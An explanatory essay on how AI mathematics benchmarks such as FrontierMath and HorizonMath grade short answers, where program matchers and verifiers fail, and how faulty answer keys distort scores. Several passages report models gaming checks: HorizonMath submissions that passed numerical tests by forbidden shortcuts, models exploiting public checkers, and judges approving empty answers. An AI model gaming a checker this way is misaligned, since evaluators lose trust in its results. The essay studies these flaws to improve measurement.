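Sometimes a computer can try every case. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* gives an example from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition that contestants sit without computers. The task is to count the ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. There are about 387 million triples, but a program that first tallies the remainders of the cubes needs to go through only 531,441 pairs. An exhaustive count proves the answer, but it tests programming more than number theory.

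Models do use these methods. Epoch AI gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think a variant of a public FrontierMath sample that depends on a formula about sorting permutations. Sometimes the model recalled the formula from the literature. When it tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by calculating small cases and extrapolating. Epoch AI notes that the private problems are designed to resist this, but they have not always done so. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, as saying that in early results, most of the "solutions" to Tier 3 problems, and many of those to Tier 2, came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding".

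A benchmark builder can make a problem's answer harder to guess by asking about an object that belongs to no obvious family, or about a quantity whose small cases take too long to compute. These methods become less effective as models get better at writing code.

### The mathematics that short answers leave out

Much of research mathematics consists of proving that something is always true or can never happen, and such results often have no short answer worth checking. A benchmark that requires short answers will therefore favour calculation and construction.

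The ten questions in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), all from the authors' own research, show how much this can exclude. Eight ask whether something is true or exists, so if a program compared only the answers, random guessing would get four of those eight right on average. The other two ask for a theorem with its proof and for an explanation of an algorithm. Abouzaid and colleagues ask for proofs. They describe their questions as a sample of what mathematicians are really working on, though they kept only questions with proofs of about five pages or less.

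RealMath's filtering shows how the choice of answer form can affect which fields a benchmark covers. In the batch that began with 14,747 theorems, combinatorics accounts for 29% of the classified questions and the analysis of partial differential equations for 1%. Some of that difference comes from how many papers and theorems each field produces. But Zhang and colleagues found that the share of combinatorics grew during filtering, which suggests that the answer form also contributed. Abouzaid and colleagues describe RealMath as skewed towards fields such as probability and statistics, but probability makes up only 3% of this batch.

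Even the problems that qualify may test a narrower set of skills than their writers intended. FrontierMath's problem writers rated how much background knowledge, precision and creativity each problem required. When Epoch AI compared these ratings with Deep Think's results, the correlations were −0.22 for background and −0.24 for precision, so the model tended to do worse on problems that demanded more of either. The correlation for creativity was only −0.09, too weak to rule out chance. Epoch AI's explanation is that a solver who knows more of the literature needs to invent less.

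Scores from 2025 also differed sharply between short-answer and proof-based competitions. Epoch AI reported that Grok 4 got 88% on a group of short-answer school competitions. On that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs, it got 12%, or 21% with a different prompt. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the answer form, because the olympiad problems were much harder.

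Benchmark builders who use short answers first point to the work these answers save. Epoch AI runs each model four times on every open problem, and a program can check the results, so no mathematician has to read a proof each time. By contrast, Abouzaid and colleagues say that their ten questions are too few to count as a benchmark, and that a typical mathematician might produce only a few such questions a year.

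Short answers also make scores easier to reproduce. xAI graded its own model's proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and reported a score of 62%. Epoch AI objected that internal graders may use different rubrics and award partial credit differently, which makes such scores hard to compare. A program that compares integers gives the same result no matter who runs it, although few people can run it on a private benchmark.

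Evan Chen, an olympiad coordinator and co-author of FrontierMath's technical report, argues that short-answer problems can be serious. Olympiad answers are often easy to guess and hard to prove, so human contestants have to write proofs. AI systems can run code, so a problem writer can replace "write a proof" with "implement an algorithm in code". This is a good response to the objection that short-answer problems must be shallow, but a weaker one to the objection that the format favors some kinds of mathematics, because many theorems have no algorithm to implement.

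Epoch AI acknowledges that its open problems have "a constructive bent", that they lean towards combinatorics and number theory, and that very many important questions cannot be included. It adds that AI may turn out to be especially good at problems of this kind. Dan Romik, another member of Epoch AI's editorial board, gave the Riemann hypothesis, then still open, as an example. A program could have checked a disproof, as Epoch AI requires, but not a proof. Epoch AI left the problem out because the consensus among mathematicians was that no counterexample exists.

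Some benchmarks combine the two approaches. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, IMProofBench, a private benchmark of research-level proof problems, has subquestions that a program can grade, but human experts still have to judge whether the full proof is correct.

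## Matching answers by program

To score a short answer, a program must find it in the model's response, turn it into a mathematical object, check that the object has the right type, and compare it with the answer key. A model that did the mathematics correctly can lose a point if the program makes an error at any of these steps.

### From response to verdict

Suppose a model ends its solution to the Auslander–Reiten item with "so the dimension is 37". A program that extracts the last number in the response gets 37, the right answer. If the model had added "which exceeds the previous value by 9", the program would have extracted 9 instead.

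Many benchmark builders ask the model to put its final answer in a box, but this doesn't always work. In one case from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the answer key listed ten whole numbers, and the model put five in one box and five in another. Two of the three rule-based matchers rejected the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that answer extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. The method is still common at research level. MathArena, the evaluation platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), uses it for 103 questions from recent papers.

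The program has to parse the extracted answer, which is still a string of characters. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the key was −4ni, with the imaginary unit i in upright type, and a model answered −4in. A matcher that used SymPy failed to match the two, although they are equal.

FrontierMath avoids most of this because the model's Python function returns an object, often an integer or a SymPy expression, instead of text. The function can also calculate the answer when it runs. For the Auslander–Reiten item, it could start from 1 and apply the recurrence eight times. Epoch AI lists the exact version of each available library, including SymPy 1.13.3, so the model can test its function before submitting it.

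The declared type helps prevent simple slips, such as returning a string instead of a whole number. Large numbers are riskier because an ordinary floating-point number has 53 binary digits of precision, so it cannot represent every whole number above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵). If a function doubles 9,007,199,254,740,993 and then halves it with Python's ordinary division sign, it returns a number that ends in 2 instead of 3. An exact comparison would reject this result even though the solver's mathematics was right.

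Sometimes a program returns no verdict because it crashes or runs out of time. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, counts these cases separately from wrong verdicts. Otherwise, a matcher that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have correctly rejected them all. Benchmark scores can hide similar failures. When Epoch AI ran Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, errors in the model's online service repeatedly caused failures on 3 of the 48 problems, which Epoch counted as incorrect. The model scored 19%, but could have scored up to six percentage points higher without those errors.

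### Exact comparison and simplification

Two whole numbers are easy to compare, but two expressions can be equal without looking alike. For example, √2 + √3 equals √(5 + 2√6), because both are positive and both square to 5 + 2√6. A string comparison would treat them as different, and so would SymPy's equality operator, which compares their structure, not their values.

To check whether two expressions are equal, a program usually subtracts one from the other and simplifies. If the result is 0, they are equal, but they may also be equal when it isn't, because the program may lack the rule it needed. For example, SymPy has a separate routine for roots inside roots, and a builder has to know when to call it.

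A program can always determine whether two expressions are equal if they contain only whole numbers, arithmetic and roots. Each expression is a root of some polynomial with whole-number coefficients, which a computer algebra system can find. Here both numbers are roots of x⁴ − 10x² + 1, whose four roots are approximately 3.146, 0.318, −0.318 and −3.146. Both numbers are close to 3.1, so they must be the same root. A few decimal digits are enough for a proof because the polynomial leaves only four possible values.

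### Testing formulas at random points

If the answer is a formula with variables, a program can substitute values into both the submitted answer and the reference answer and see whether the results agree. This is useful when expanding the formula would take too long. For example, a product of 40 factors, each the sum of two different variables, expands to about a trillion terms, but a computer can evaluate the unexpanded product almost instantly.

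For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the probability of accepting a wrong answer. Suppose two different polynomials have total degree at most d, and the checker picks each variable's value at random from a set of N numbers. The probability that the polynomials agree at that point is at most d/N. With d = 40 and N = 10⁹, the probability of a false accept is at most 4 × 10⁻⁸, and a second independent test lowers this bound to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Equal polynomials agree everywhere, so there are no false rejects if the arithmetic is exact.

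With only one variable, the checker doesn't need randomness. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so agreement at d + 1 points proves they are equal. Four points would be enough for the Peisert graph's cubic formula, if the submission is also a polynomial of degree at most 3.

The bound doesn't apply to other functions. The function sin(πq) is 0 at every whole number, so someone could add it to the Peisert formula and pass any test that used only whole numbers. Testing values outside the problem's range can make a checker reject a correct answer. In RealMath's example, the number of shallow centrosymmetric permutations is n²/4 + 1 for even n. A solver might submit ⌊n²/4⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down, which is correct for every even n. But at n = 3 the key's formula gives 3.25 and the submission gives 3, so the builder has to specify which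 values to test.

### Why no equality test works for every formula

In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no program can decide, for every formula in a certain class, whether it equals 0 for all x. The class consists of formulas built from the variable x, rational numbers, π and the natural logarithm of 2 by addition, subtraction, multiplication and composition, using the exponential, sine and absolute-value functions. Two formulas are equal exactly when their difference is 0 everywhere, so no program can decide equality for every pair of these formulas either.

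Roughly, the proof relies on the sine function's ability to pick out whole numbers, as sin(πq) does above. With it, one can write a formula that is 0 everywhere exactly when a given equation has no solution in whole numbers. No program can decide for every equation whether such a solution exists, so a matcher that accepts arbitrary formulas of this kind must sometimes be wrong or fail to return a result.

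Constants without a variable present a different difficulty. A program that keeps calculating digits will eventually find the difference between two unequal constants, but it can't confirm that two constants are equal this way, because however many digits match, a later one might differ.

### Numerical tolerance

In practice, a checker that compares numbers has to stop somewhere. The constant e^(π√163) shows how misleading the result can be. Its value is

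262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

Suppose the key contains e^(π√163) and a model submits 262,537,412,640,768,744. The submission is wrong because e^(π√163) is transcendental and therefore not a whole number, but it is too large by only about 7.5 × 10⁻¹³. Near this size, double-precision floating-point numbers are 32 apart, and the key and the submission both round to the same one. A floating-point comparison therefore accepts the wrong answer.

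In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, rounding the exponent π√163 can shift the calculated constant by up to about 930. The builder has to set a tolerance wide enough to allow for that error, and any such tolerance also accepts the whole number. A checker would need 30 significant digits to distinguish the constant from the whole number.

The theory of elliptic curves explains this near miss. It shows that e^(π√163) equals 640,320³ + 744 − 196,884/e^(π√163), apart from much smaller terms. Research problems often involve this kind of structure, so a benchmark builder cannot estimate the risk of a false match by assuming the digits are random.

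Tolerance is more harmful when a checker applies it to whole numbers. One of the four matchers that Xin tested accepts any number within 0.01% of the key. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the key was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the key was smaller. ExpertMath's Coxeter group item has the answer 11,504, so this matcher would also accept 11,503. If the answer were the x in the smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1, which is 1,766,319,049, it would accept any whole number within about 176,000 of it. An author who chose a large answer to prevent guessing would get much less protection than intended.

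### Checkers that need no answer key

FrontierMath: Open Problems has no answer key, so programs that Epoch AI calls verifiers test whether a submission has the properties the problem requires. Some verifiers only substitute whole numbers into an equation, while others rely on specialised mathematical software.

One problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23, with whole-number coefficients, whose Galois group is M₂₃. The Galois group consists of the rearrangements of the roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them. Epoch AI notes that a computer can quickly check a candidate, although no known technique can find a solution. One check is to factor the polynomial modulo many different primes, ignoring the few that produce repeated factors. The degrees of the factors add up to 23, and of the 1,255 possible patterns of degrees, only 12 can occur if the Galois group is M₂₃. Any other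 pattern rules the candidate out. If thousands of primes give a variety of these 12 patterns and no others, the group is almost certainly M₂₃, and algebra software can then confirm it.

Other problems ask for a construction that works for every positive whole number n. No program can test every n, so the model submits an algorithm and the verifier runs it on a challenge set. According to Epoch AI's announcement of the benchmark, this set contains values of n that have no known construction and are too large for a search. Success is strong evidence that the algorithm works for every n, but it isn't a proof. Epoch AI accepts this evidence because requiring a proof would exclude many of the problems.

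A verifier is hard to test when nobody has a correct solution to give it. Epoch AI tests its verifiers on variants of each problem that have known solutions, and has people and AI models review the code. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the variants, which provided some realistic test submissions. These tests can show that a verifier accepts correct solutions to the easier problem, but they are less likely to reveal that it also accepts an unexpected kind of wrong submission. Epoch AI expects to adjust some verifiers, and it adds a solution to the published total only after a mathematician confirms it.

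A verifier can often check only one of the two possible outcomes. For example, it can confirm that a polynomial has the group M₂₃, but it cannot check an argument that no such polynomial exists. Epoch AI roughly estimates that at least 10% of its problems, and probably fewer than 40%, have no solution that a verifier could accept, so a model's failure on one of them may not reflect its ability. One of Epoch AI's problems amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. Epoch AI included it because the question is significant and mathematicians had no consensus on whether the conjecture is true.

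*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, which takes a similar approach but publishes its checkers. Of its 113 problems, 103 were unsolved when the team chose them. The table compares HorizonMath's three kinds of test with Epoch AI's challenge sets.

| Submission | What the checker does | What a pass establishes, if the checker is sound |
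|---|---|---|
| Closed form for a constant (HorizonMath) | Compares up to 20 digits with a reference value | Strong evidence that the formula is right |
| Object that beats a published record (HorizonMath) | Checks the object and recalculates its score | The record has fallen |
| Object that nobody has found before (HorizonMath) | Tests every required property | The object exists |
| Algorithm for every n (Open Problems) | Runs it on a challenge set | Strong evidence that the algorithm works in general |

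One problem asks for a record-breaking set of seven rows of six whole numbers, each row starting at 0 and increasing. The 105 differences between entries in the same row must all be distinct, and the largest entry must be at most 111, one less than the best published value. A short program can check an answer exactly. The largest entry cannot be below 105, because the differences are 105 distinct positive whole numbers and none can exceed the largest entry.

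The closed-form problems are harder to check fairly, because a model could match the reference value by integrating numerically or typing in a long decimal, neither of which would be a discovery. Wang and colleagues therefore show the model at most five significant figures of the value and use a language model to look for forbidden operations in the submitted code. GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved 13 problems, and another 16 of its submissions passed the numerical test but broke the rules, so its score would have more than doubled without this screening.

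Matching twenty digits would not be enough for every constant. A checker that counts significant digits would accept the nearest whole number in place of e^(π√163). For one of the constants that GPT-5.4 Pro solved, Wang and colleagues compared the formula with the reference value to 140 digits and included a derivation.

Publishing the checkers lets anyone rerun the tests and look for bugs. It also lets a developer run a model against a checker until something passes, which makes loopholes more serious. Epoch AI's private verifiers are harder to exploit this way, but outsiders must pay to inspect them.

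### How often rule-based matchers are wrong

Most measurements of matching errors come from research on training, where a matching program's result is used as the model's reward. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular matchers on answers to problems from four training sets. More than 99% of the answers that the matchers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% in one of the harder sets. GPT-4o labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000. False rejections were more common for stronger models, which could solve problems with more complicated answers.

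Xin avoided needing such labels by rewriting correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop. Any rejection was therefore certain to be an error. The table gives the results for the kinds of rewriting that each matcher is supposed to handle.

| Matcher | Equivalent answers accepted | Answers that received a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
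| Exact, then numerical, then SymPy comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

The last two rows show two settings of the same library, which disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the errors in the LaTeX setting. These matchers fail on cases well within the limit that Richardson's theorem sets for any matcher. Real models don't produce these variations equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for a benchmark.

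A FrontierMath submission is a Python object, so a stray full stop in the model's prose cannot affect the submitted answer. The closest evidence for that format comes from *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, in which Snopov and Magai (2026) gave fifteen AI systems 133 research-level problems from RealMath, with and without access to mathematical software. They required answers that SymPy could read, then used a program to test whether the difference between each answer and the reference answer simplified to 0.

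SymPy accepted 39.2% of the 3,990 answers. Three language models judged the rest and accepted 747 more by majority vote, which raised the success rate to 58%. If the judges were right, SymPy had rejected about a third of the correct answers. The judges were unanimous in 97.2% of cases, and Snopov and Magai inspected 30% of the cases by hand. However, the three judges were also being tested, so they sometimes judged their own answers. Even if a fair number of the 747 were accepted by mistake, requiring SymPy's format clearly did not prevent false rejections.

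In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected a faulty grader for a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three reasoning settings had all solved. Tier 4 has 48 private problems, so each is worth about two percentage points. If the old grader rejected all five answers, those five scores were each about two points too low. The scores of models that failed the problem were unaffected.

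### Language models as judges of equivalence

A language model can recognise that two answers are equivalent without a separate rule for each notation. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of Korean university-entrance mathematics, used GPT-5 for this. On 70,431 responses to questions with whole-number answers, GPT-5 agreed with a rule-based matcher 99.31% of the time. It accepted 351 answers that the matcher rejected and rejected 132 that the matcher accepted. The comparison leaves out another quarter of the responses, where the rules failed to extract an answer and a model judge would have been most useful.

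Aggarwal and colleagues sampled 200 disagreements between the rule-based matcher Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3, from a set of answers that included matrices, intervals and formulas with several cases. In half of the sample only Math-Verify had accepted the answer, and in the other half only o3 had. They kept the 168 disagreements on which two human annotators gave the same verdict, and the humans sided with o3 in 94% of these. The humans judged 93 of the pairs not equivalent, and o3 made at most ten mistakes, so Math-Verify must have accepted at least 83 wrong answers. The sample doesn't give an overall error rate because it contains only disagreements, but it shows that the near-perfect record of rule-based matchers on simpler answers may not carry over to complicated ones.

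Judges can also be too lenient. In another example from *Hybrid Reinforcement*, the key describes functions of the form ax + b, where a is positive and meets a condition on its prime factors. The model's answer, as printed, states the condition on prime factors but omits the word "positive", and o3 accepted it. The omission is harmless if the problem asks only for increasing functions, but otherwise the answer includes functions that the key excludes. A judge therefore needs the problem as well as the two answers.

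Error rates vary widely between judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on competition problems in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. They also report that some judges approve responses that contain no answer, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B approved such responses 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. These are older models, and a model taking a benchmark is unlikely to submit such a response unless its training rewarded doing so.

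Many builders combine the two methods by sending a judge only the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues found that this raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. The judge receives mostly difficult cases. The best specialised judge they tested accepted 86% of the correct answers among the rejects, and about one in ten of the answers it accepted was wrong. Because the judge never receives answers that the rules accept, it can't correct the rules' false accepts, so builders still have to compare whole numbers exactly.

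## Finding errors in the answer key

None of these matching methods helps if the answer key is wrong. Experts had reviewed every FrontierMath problem, but when Epoch AI rechecked the whole benchmark in 2026, it had to correct or remove 42% of the problems.

### From 5% to 42%

In November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random subsample of FrontierMath problems had found errors in about 1 in 20. They considered this rate comparable to those of other major benchmarks, such as the image collection ImageNet, and planned more expert review and larger bounties for reporting errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gave the estimate at release as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities in the problem statement as well as faults in the answer key or the checker. By October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of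 the problems.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review, still under way, had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised to publish corrected scores after a thorough human review. Version 2 came out on 12 June. The table uses the counts in Epoch AI's changelog.

| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
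| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Faults were about as common in Tier 4 as in the lower tiers, but they were harder to repair. Epoch dropped 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and 5 of the 128 in Tiers 1 to 3. If the argument behind a research-level problem fails, the author may have no other answer to put in the key.

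Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". The changelog doesn't give separate counts for errors in the statements, the answer key and the checkers. Correcting them raised every model's score but left the models in a similar order.

In an earlier case, Epoch AI discovered in January 2026 that it had misstated PLD1, one of the benchmark's public problems. Several models had answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the question as printed, but received no credit. Models do not arrive at the same twelve-digit number by luck, so their agreement was strong evidence that the printed question had a definite answer, but not that it was the question the problem's author had meant to ask. Epoch corrected the statement but did not change the old scores on the public problems, because it publishes those problems only as examples.

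### Why the first reviews found so few

An unlucky sample is not a plausible explanation. If reviewers checked only 20 problems from a set in which 42% were faulty, and recognised every fault they met, the chance of their finding at most one faulty problem would be about 1 in 3,500. A larger sample would make this even less likely.

The benchmark's growth after those reviews doesn't explain the difference either. A version from late November 2024 had 180 problems, and Tiers 1 to 3 later had 300. If 5% of the first 180 were faulty, they would account for 9 of the 128 faulty problems in these tiers. The other 119 would have to be among the 120 problems that Epoch added later.

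The reviewers must therefore have missed most of the errors. If they applied the same standard as the 2026 audit, they caught about one in eight. They may have applied a looser standard, since a specialist who knows what the author meant can overlook an ambiguity that would mislead a model. Time probably mattered too, because a reviewer who reads the author's solution instead of spending days on the problem may repeat the author's mistake.

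In 2024, models were little help in finding errors in answer keys, because a weak model fails most problems, whether or not their keys are correct. If 42% of the problems have faulty keys and no model matches a faulty key, these problems make up about 42% of the failures of a model that solves 2% of the problems with correct keys. For a model that solves 90% of the problems with correct keys, they make up about 88% of the failures.

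Two reviewers working separately can estimate how many errors they have missed. Suppose one finds 6 faulty problems among 100 and the other finds 5, with only one problem on both lists. The second reviewer caught one-sixth of the errors the first had found. If the second reviewer caught the same share of all the errors, the total would be about 30. The true number is probably higher, because errors that are hard for one reviewer to spot tend to be hard for the other.

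A sample with no errors needs the same caution. *VeRA* (2026) describes a method that generates new variants of competition problems and uses a program to supply the answers. Experts audited 220 variants and passed all of them, but 11 were fallback restatements, leaving 209 generated variants. If more than 1.4% of such variants were faulty, a sample of 209 would contain no errors less than 5% of the time, so the upper bound on the error rate is 1.4% at 95% confidence. Variants in the same family share an answer program and might share an error. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the bound to 2.0%.

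Both bounds assume that the auditors notice every error. If they noticed only one in eight, the 1.4% would become about 11%. Auditors probably do much better than that on competition problems, but errors become more common as problems get harder, even with this method. When VeRA generated harder versions of existing problems, 566 of 2,299 failed the first audit, and repairs fixed 454 of those.

### What a faulty key does to a score

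Let e be the share of faulty problems, a the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and m the chance that it matches the key on a faulty one. The measured score is

(1 − e)a + em.

If 42% of the problems have faulty keys (e = 0.42), a model that solves 90% of the other problems and never matches a faulty key scores 0.58 × 0.9, or about 52%. A perfect solver would score 58%.

If m is the same for every model, a faulty key shrinks the differences between the models' scores but does not change their order, which fits Epoch's finding that the rankings stayed similar. Two models ten points apart on the sound problems are only 5.8 points apart in the measured scores, and the uncertainty in each score on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1 to 3 is around three points.

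Rankings can change if m differs between models. A model with a = 0.9 and m = 0 scores 52.2%. Another with a = 0.85 and m = 0.1 scores 53.5%, so it ranks higher even though it is worse at the mathematics.

In practice m is above zero, partly because models can answer the intended question instead of the one written. The ExpertMath paper by Son and colleagues includes a model-written question about lattice paths from (0, 0) to (15, 12) with unit steps east and north. It asks how many of these paths never touch or rise above the line y = 4x/5 after the origin. But the point (15, 12) is on that line, so every path touches it at the end, and the literal answer is 0. The endpoint was almost certainly meant to be exempt, in which case the answer is 610,270. If that is the number in the key, a model will match it only if it assumes the exemption.

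A model can match a wrong entry in the answer key by making the same mistake as the author or by guessing a small number that happens to agree. It could also reproduce the error because it saw the key in training. If a model repeatedly returns wrong values from the key that no natural mistake would produce, it has probably seen the key, so the builder of a private benchmark can use these entries to check for leaks.

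The formula gives only a rough estimate of how good a model was on the old version. Epoch AI had measured GPT-5.4 Pro at 50% on Tiers 1 to 3, where 43% of the problems were faulty. The model solved 87% of the sound problems if it never matched a faulty key, but 72% if it matched one in five faulty keys.

### The 2025 estimate of what models could reach

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 any current model could solve, given enough attempts. A single run of GPT-5 solved 29%. Thirty-two runs together solved 46%, but each doubling of runs added fewer new problems than the last. Adding 95 runs of other models and setups brought the total to 165 problems, or 57%. Epoch extrapolated from these trends to a limit of 70%. After allowing a cautious 10% for faulty problems, it concluded that the remaining 20% were likely out of reach for the models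 of the time.

The later audit casts doubt on that last step, though this is an inference from Epoch's published figures and not a conclusion Epoch has drawn. If the private problems had the same share of faults as Tiers 1 to 3 as a whole, about 166 of the 290 were sound. If the models matched no faulty keys, the 165 problems they solved were nearly all of the sound ones. If 30 of the 165 were matches with faulty keys, about 31 sound problems remained unsolved, or 11% of the 290. For that share to be 20%, the models would have had to match nearly half of the faulty keys at least once, which seems high, though pooling 127 runs gives them many chances.

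Epoch also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none. If 30 of the solved problems had faulty keys, about 94 of the 125 unsolved problems were faulty. Seven or eight of the ten would then have been faulty, and extra attempts would have helped little. At the time, though, the result looked like evidence that the problems were too hard.

The 70% limit still looks reasonable as a forecast of the measured score, since the old key allowed little more than 57% plus whatever models gained by matching faulty entries. The mistake was to treat the remaining 30% as beyond the models' ability. Skuse reported in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that the team behind FrontierMath expected it to saturate in the next year or two. The record at the time was GPT-5.4 Pro's 50%, which may already have been close to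 the highest score possible on the uncorrected key.

Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected problems, but it is a much later model, so its score doesn't show how many of them models could have solved in October 2025. Running the 2025 models on version 2 would test this directly.

### What agreement between models can prove

If several strong models give the same answer and the key has a different one, the key may be wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a test of this idea on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, gave 5,406 of its questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer and the key had a different one. Yue and Vance could resolve 63 of these disputes,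 and the key was wrong in all 63.

In one question, an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both US net exports and GDP would fall. The models all answered that net exports would fall and GDP would not change, because the purchase raises consumption and lowers net exports by the same amount.

The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other, experts chose an option that matched neither the models' answer nor the answer key. Unanimous disagreement with the key was an excellent sign that something was wrong with a question, but a slightly less reliable guide to the right answer.

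Requiring all twelve models to disagree with the key also missed many errors. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 of the keys in the comparison. All twelve models' answers differed from the original key in only 34 of those cases, so the rule would have missed the other 51, or 60%. In some of those, at least one model probably matched the wrong key. A looser rule, such as ten models out of twelve, would catch more errors but raise more false alarms.

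Agreement among models is much less reliable for creating an answer key than for checking one. Besides its expert-written problems, ExpertMath has 425 questions that models generated from published theorems. Son and colleagues took provisional answers to these from Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5-Pro and Grok-4, and kept only the questions on which all three agreed.

One of the printed examples concerns the regular simplex, the shape that generalises the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron to n dimensions. Let S be its total surface area and V its volume. The question asks for Sⁿ/Vⁿ⁻¹ when n = 6, and it instructs the solver to use a "known relation":

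Sⁿ/Vⁿ⁻¹ = nⁿ × (n + 1)^((n − 1)/2) × n!

A triangle with sides of length 1 is enough to show that the relation is false. In two dimensions, S is the perimeter and V is the area, so the left side is the perimeter squared divided by the area. The perimeter is 3 and the area is √3/4, so the left side is 9 ÷ (√3/4) ≈ 20.8, while the right side is 4 × √3 × 2 ≈ 13.9.

The correct one takes a few lines to derive. A regular n-dimensional simplex with edges of length 1 has volume √(n + 1)/(n! × 2^(n/2)). Its surface consists of n + 1 regular simplices of one dimension lower, whose volumes come from the same formula. Substituting both and simplifying gives

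Sⁿ/Vⁿ⁻¹ = n^(3n/2) × (n + 1)^((n + 1)/2) / n!

The correct formula gives 20.8 for a triangle, which is the right value. For n = 6 it gives about 12.7 million, while the question's relation gives about 4.35 billion, 343 times as much. The question's relation comes from a machine-extracted copy of the paper, but a single misread symbol cannot explain the error because the relation differs from the correct formula in three places.

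The agreement filter can't distinguish a sound question from one that leads every solver to the same false answer. It would keep this question whether all three models followed the instruction and gave the false answer, 4.35 billion, or ignored it, derived the formula, and gave the true answer, 12.7 million. It would remove the question only if the models disagreed.

Son and colleagues warn that the labels come from model agreement instead of expert verification, and that the data alone are not suitable for establishing their method. They tested the method on the expert-written problems first.

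Adding models to the vote helps less than it seems. Epoch AI sorted its 127 runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 solved problems were solved in at least two groups. Epoch concluded that models from different developers do not have very different skills. Such models probably share many weaknesses too, so twelve matching answers are much weaker evidence than they would be if the models were independent.

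### Auditing a key

An audit can begin with problems where strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, and with problems that no model solves. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong entries in the key of a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. One of them listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions with scores near zero were sound. Some were difficult, and others depended on an image or on another question that the models had not seen.

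The auditor also needs a random sample of the remaining problems, including ones that models appear to get right. An audit limited to the models' failures can only raise scores, because it misses questions like the simplex one, where the models gave the same false value as the key.

Each suspect problem then goes back to its author, who ideally solves it again before seeing the models' answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop that scheduled several such checks. Several mistakes were found early, when contributors wrote out their solutions in full. All the contributors could also see each other's questions and solutions and the models' answers, and the resulting discussions led to corrections, some of them major. A language model then reviewed each submission for typos, inconsistencies, missing content and faulty reasoning. Finally, the authors re-examined the questions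 that every model had failed.

If the author and the models still disagree, a third person can often settle the matter without solving the whole problem. Checking a small case was enough for the simplex relation and the plane-partition formula. When no small case exists, someone has to solve the problem independently by another method.

The location of the fault determines what has to happen to existing scores.

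| Fault | Repair | Existing scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry in the key | Replace the entry | Re-grade the stored submissions |
| Bug in the checker | Fix the program | Re-grade the stored submissions |
| Error or ambiguity in the statement | Rewrite the statement | Run the models again on that problem |
| No repair possible | Remove the problem | Recalculate over the problems that remain |

The January 2026 corrections to Tier 4 fixed a faulty problem statement as well as the faulty grader. Epoch AI reran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it. Leaving out the weaker models saved money and had little effect on their scores, because each problem is worth two points and a model with a 10% chance of solving this one would gain only 0.2 points on average.

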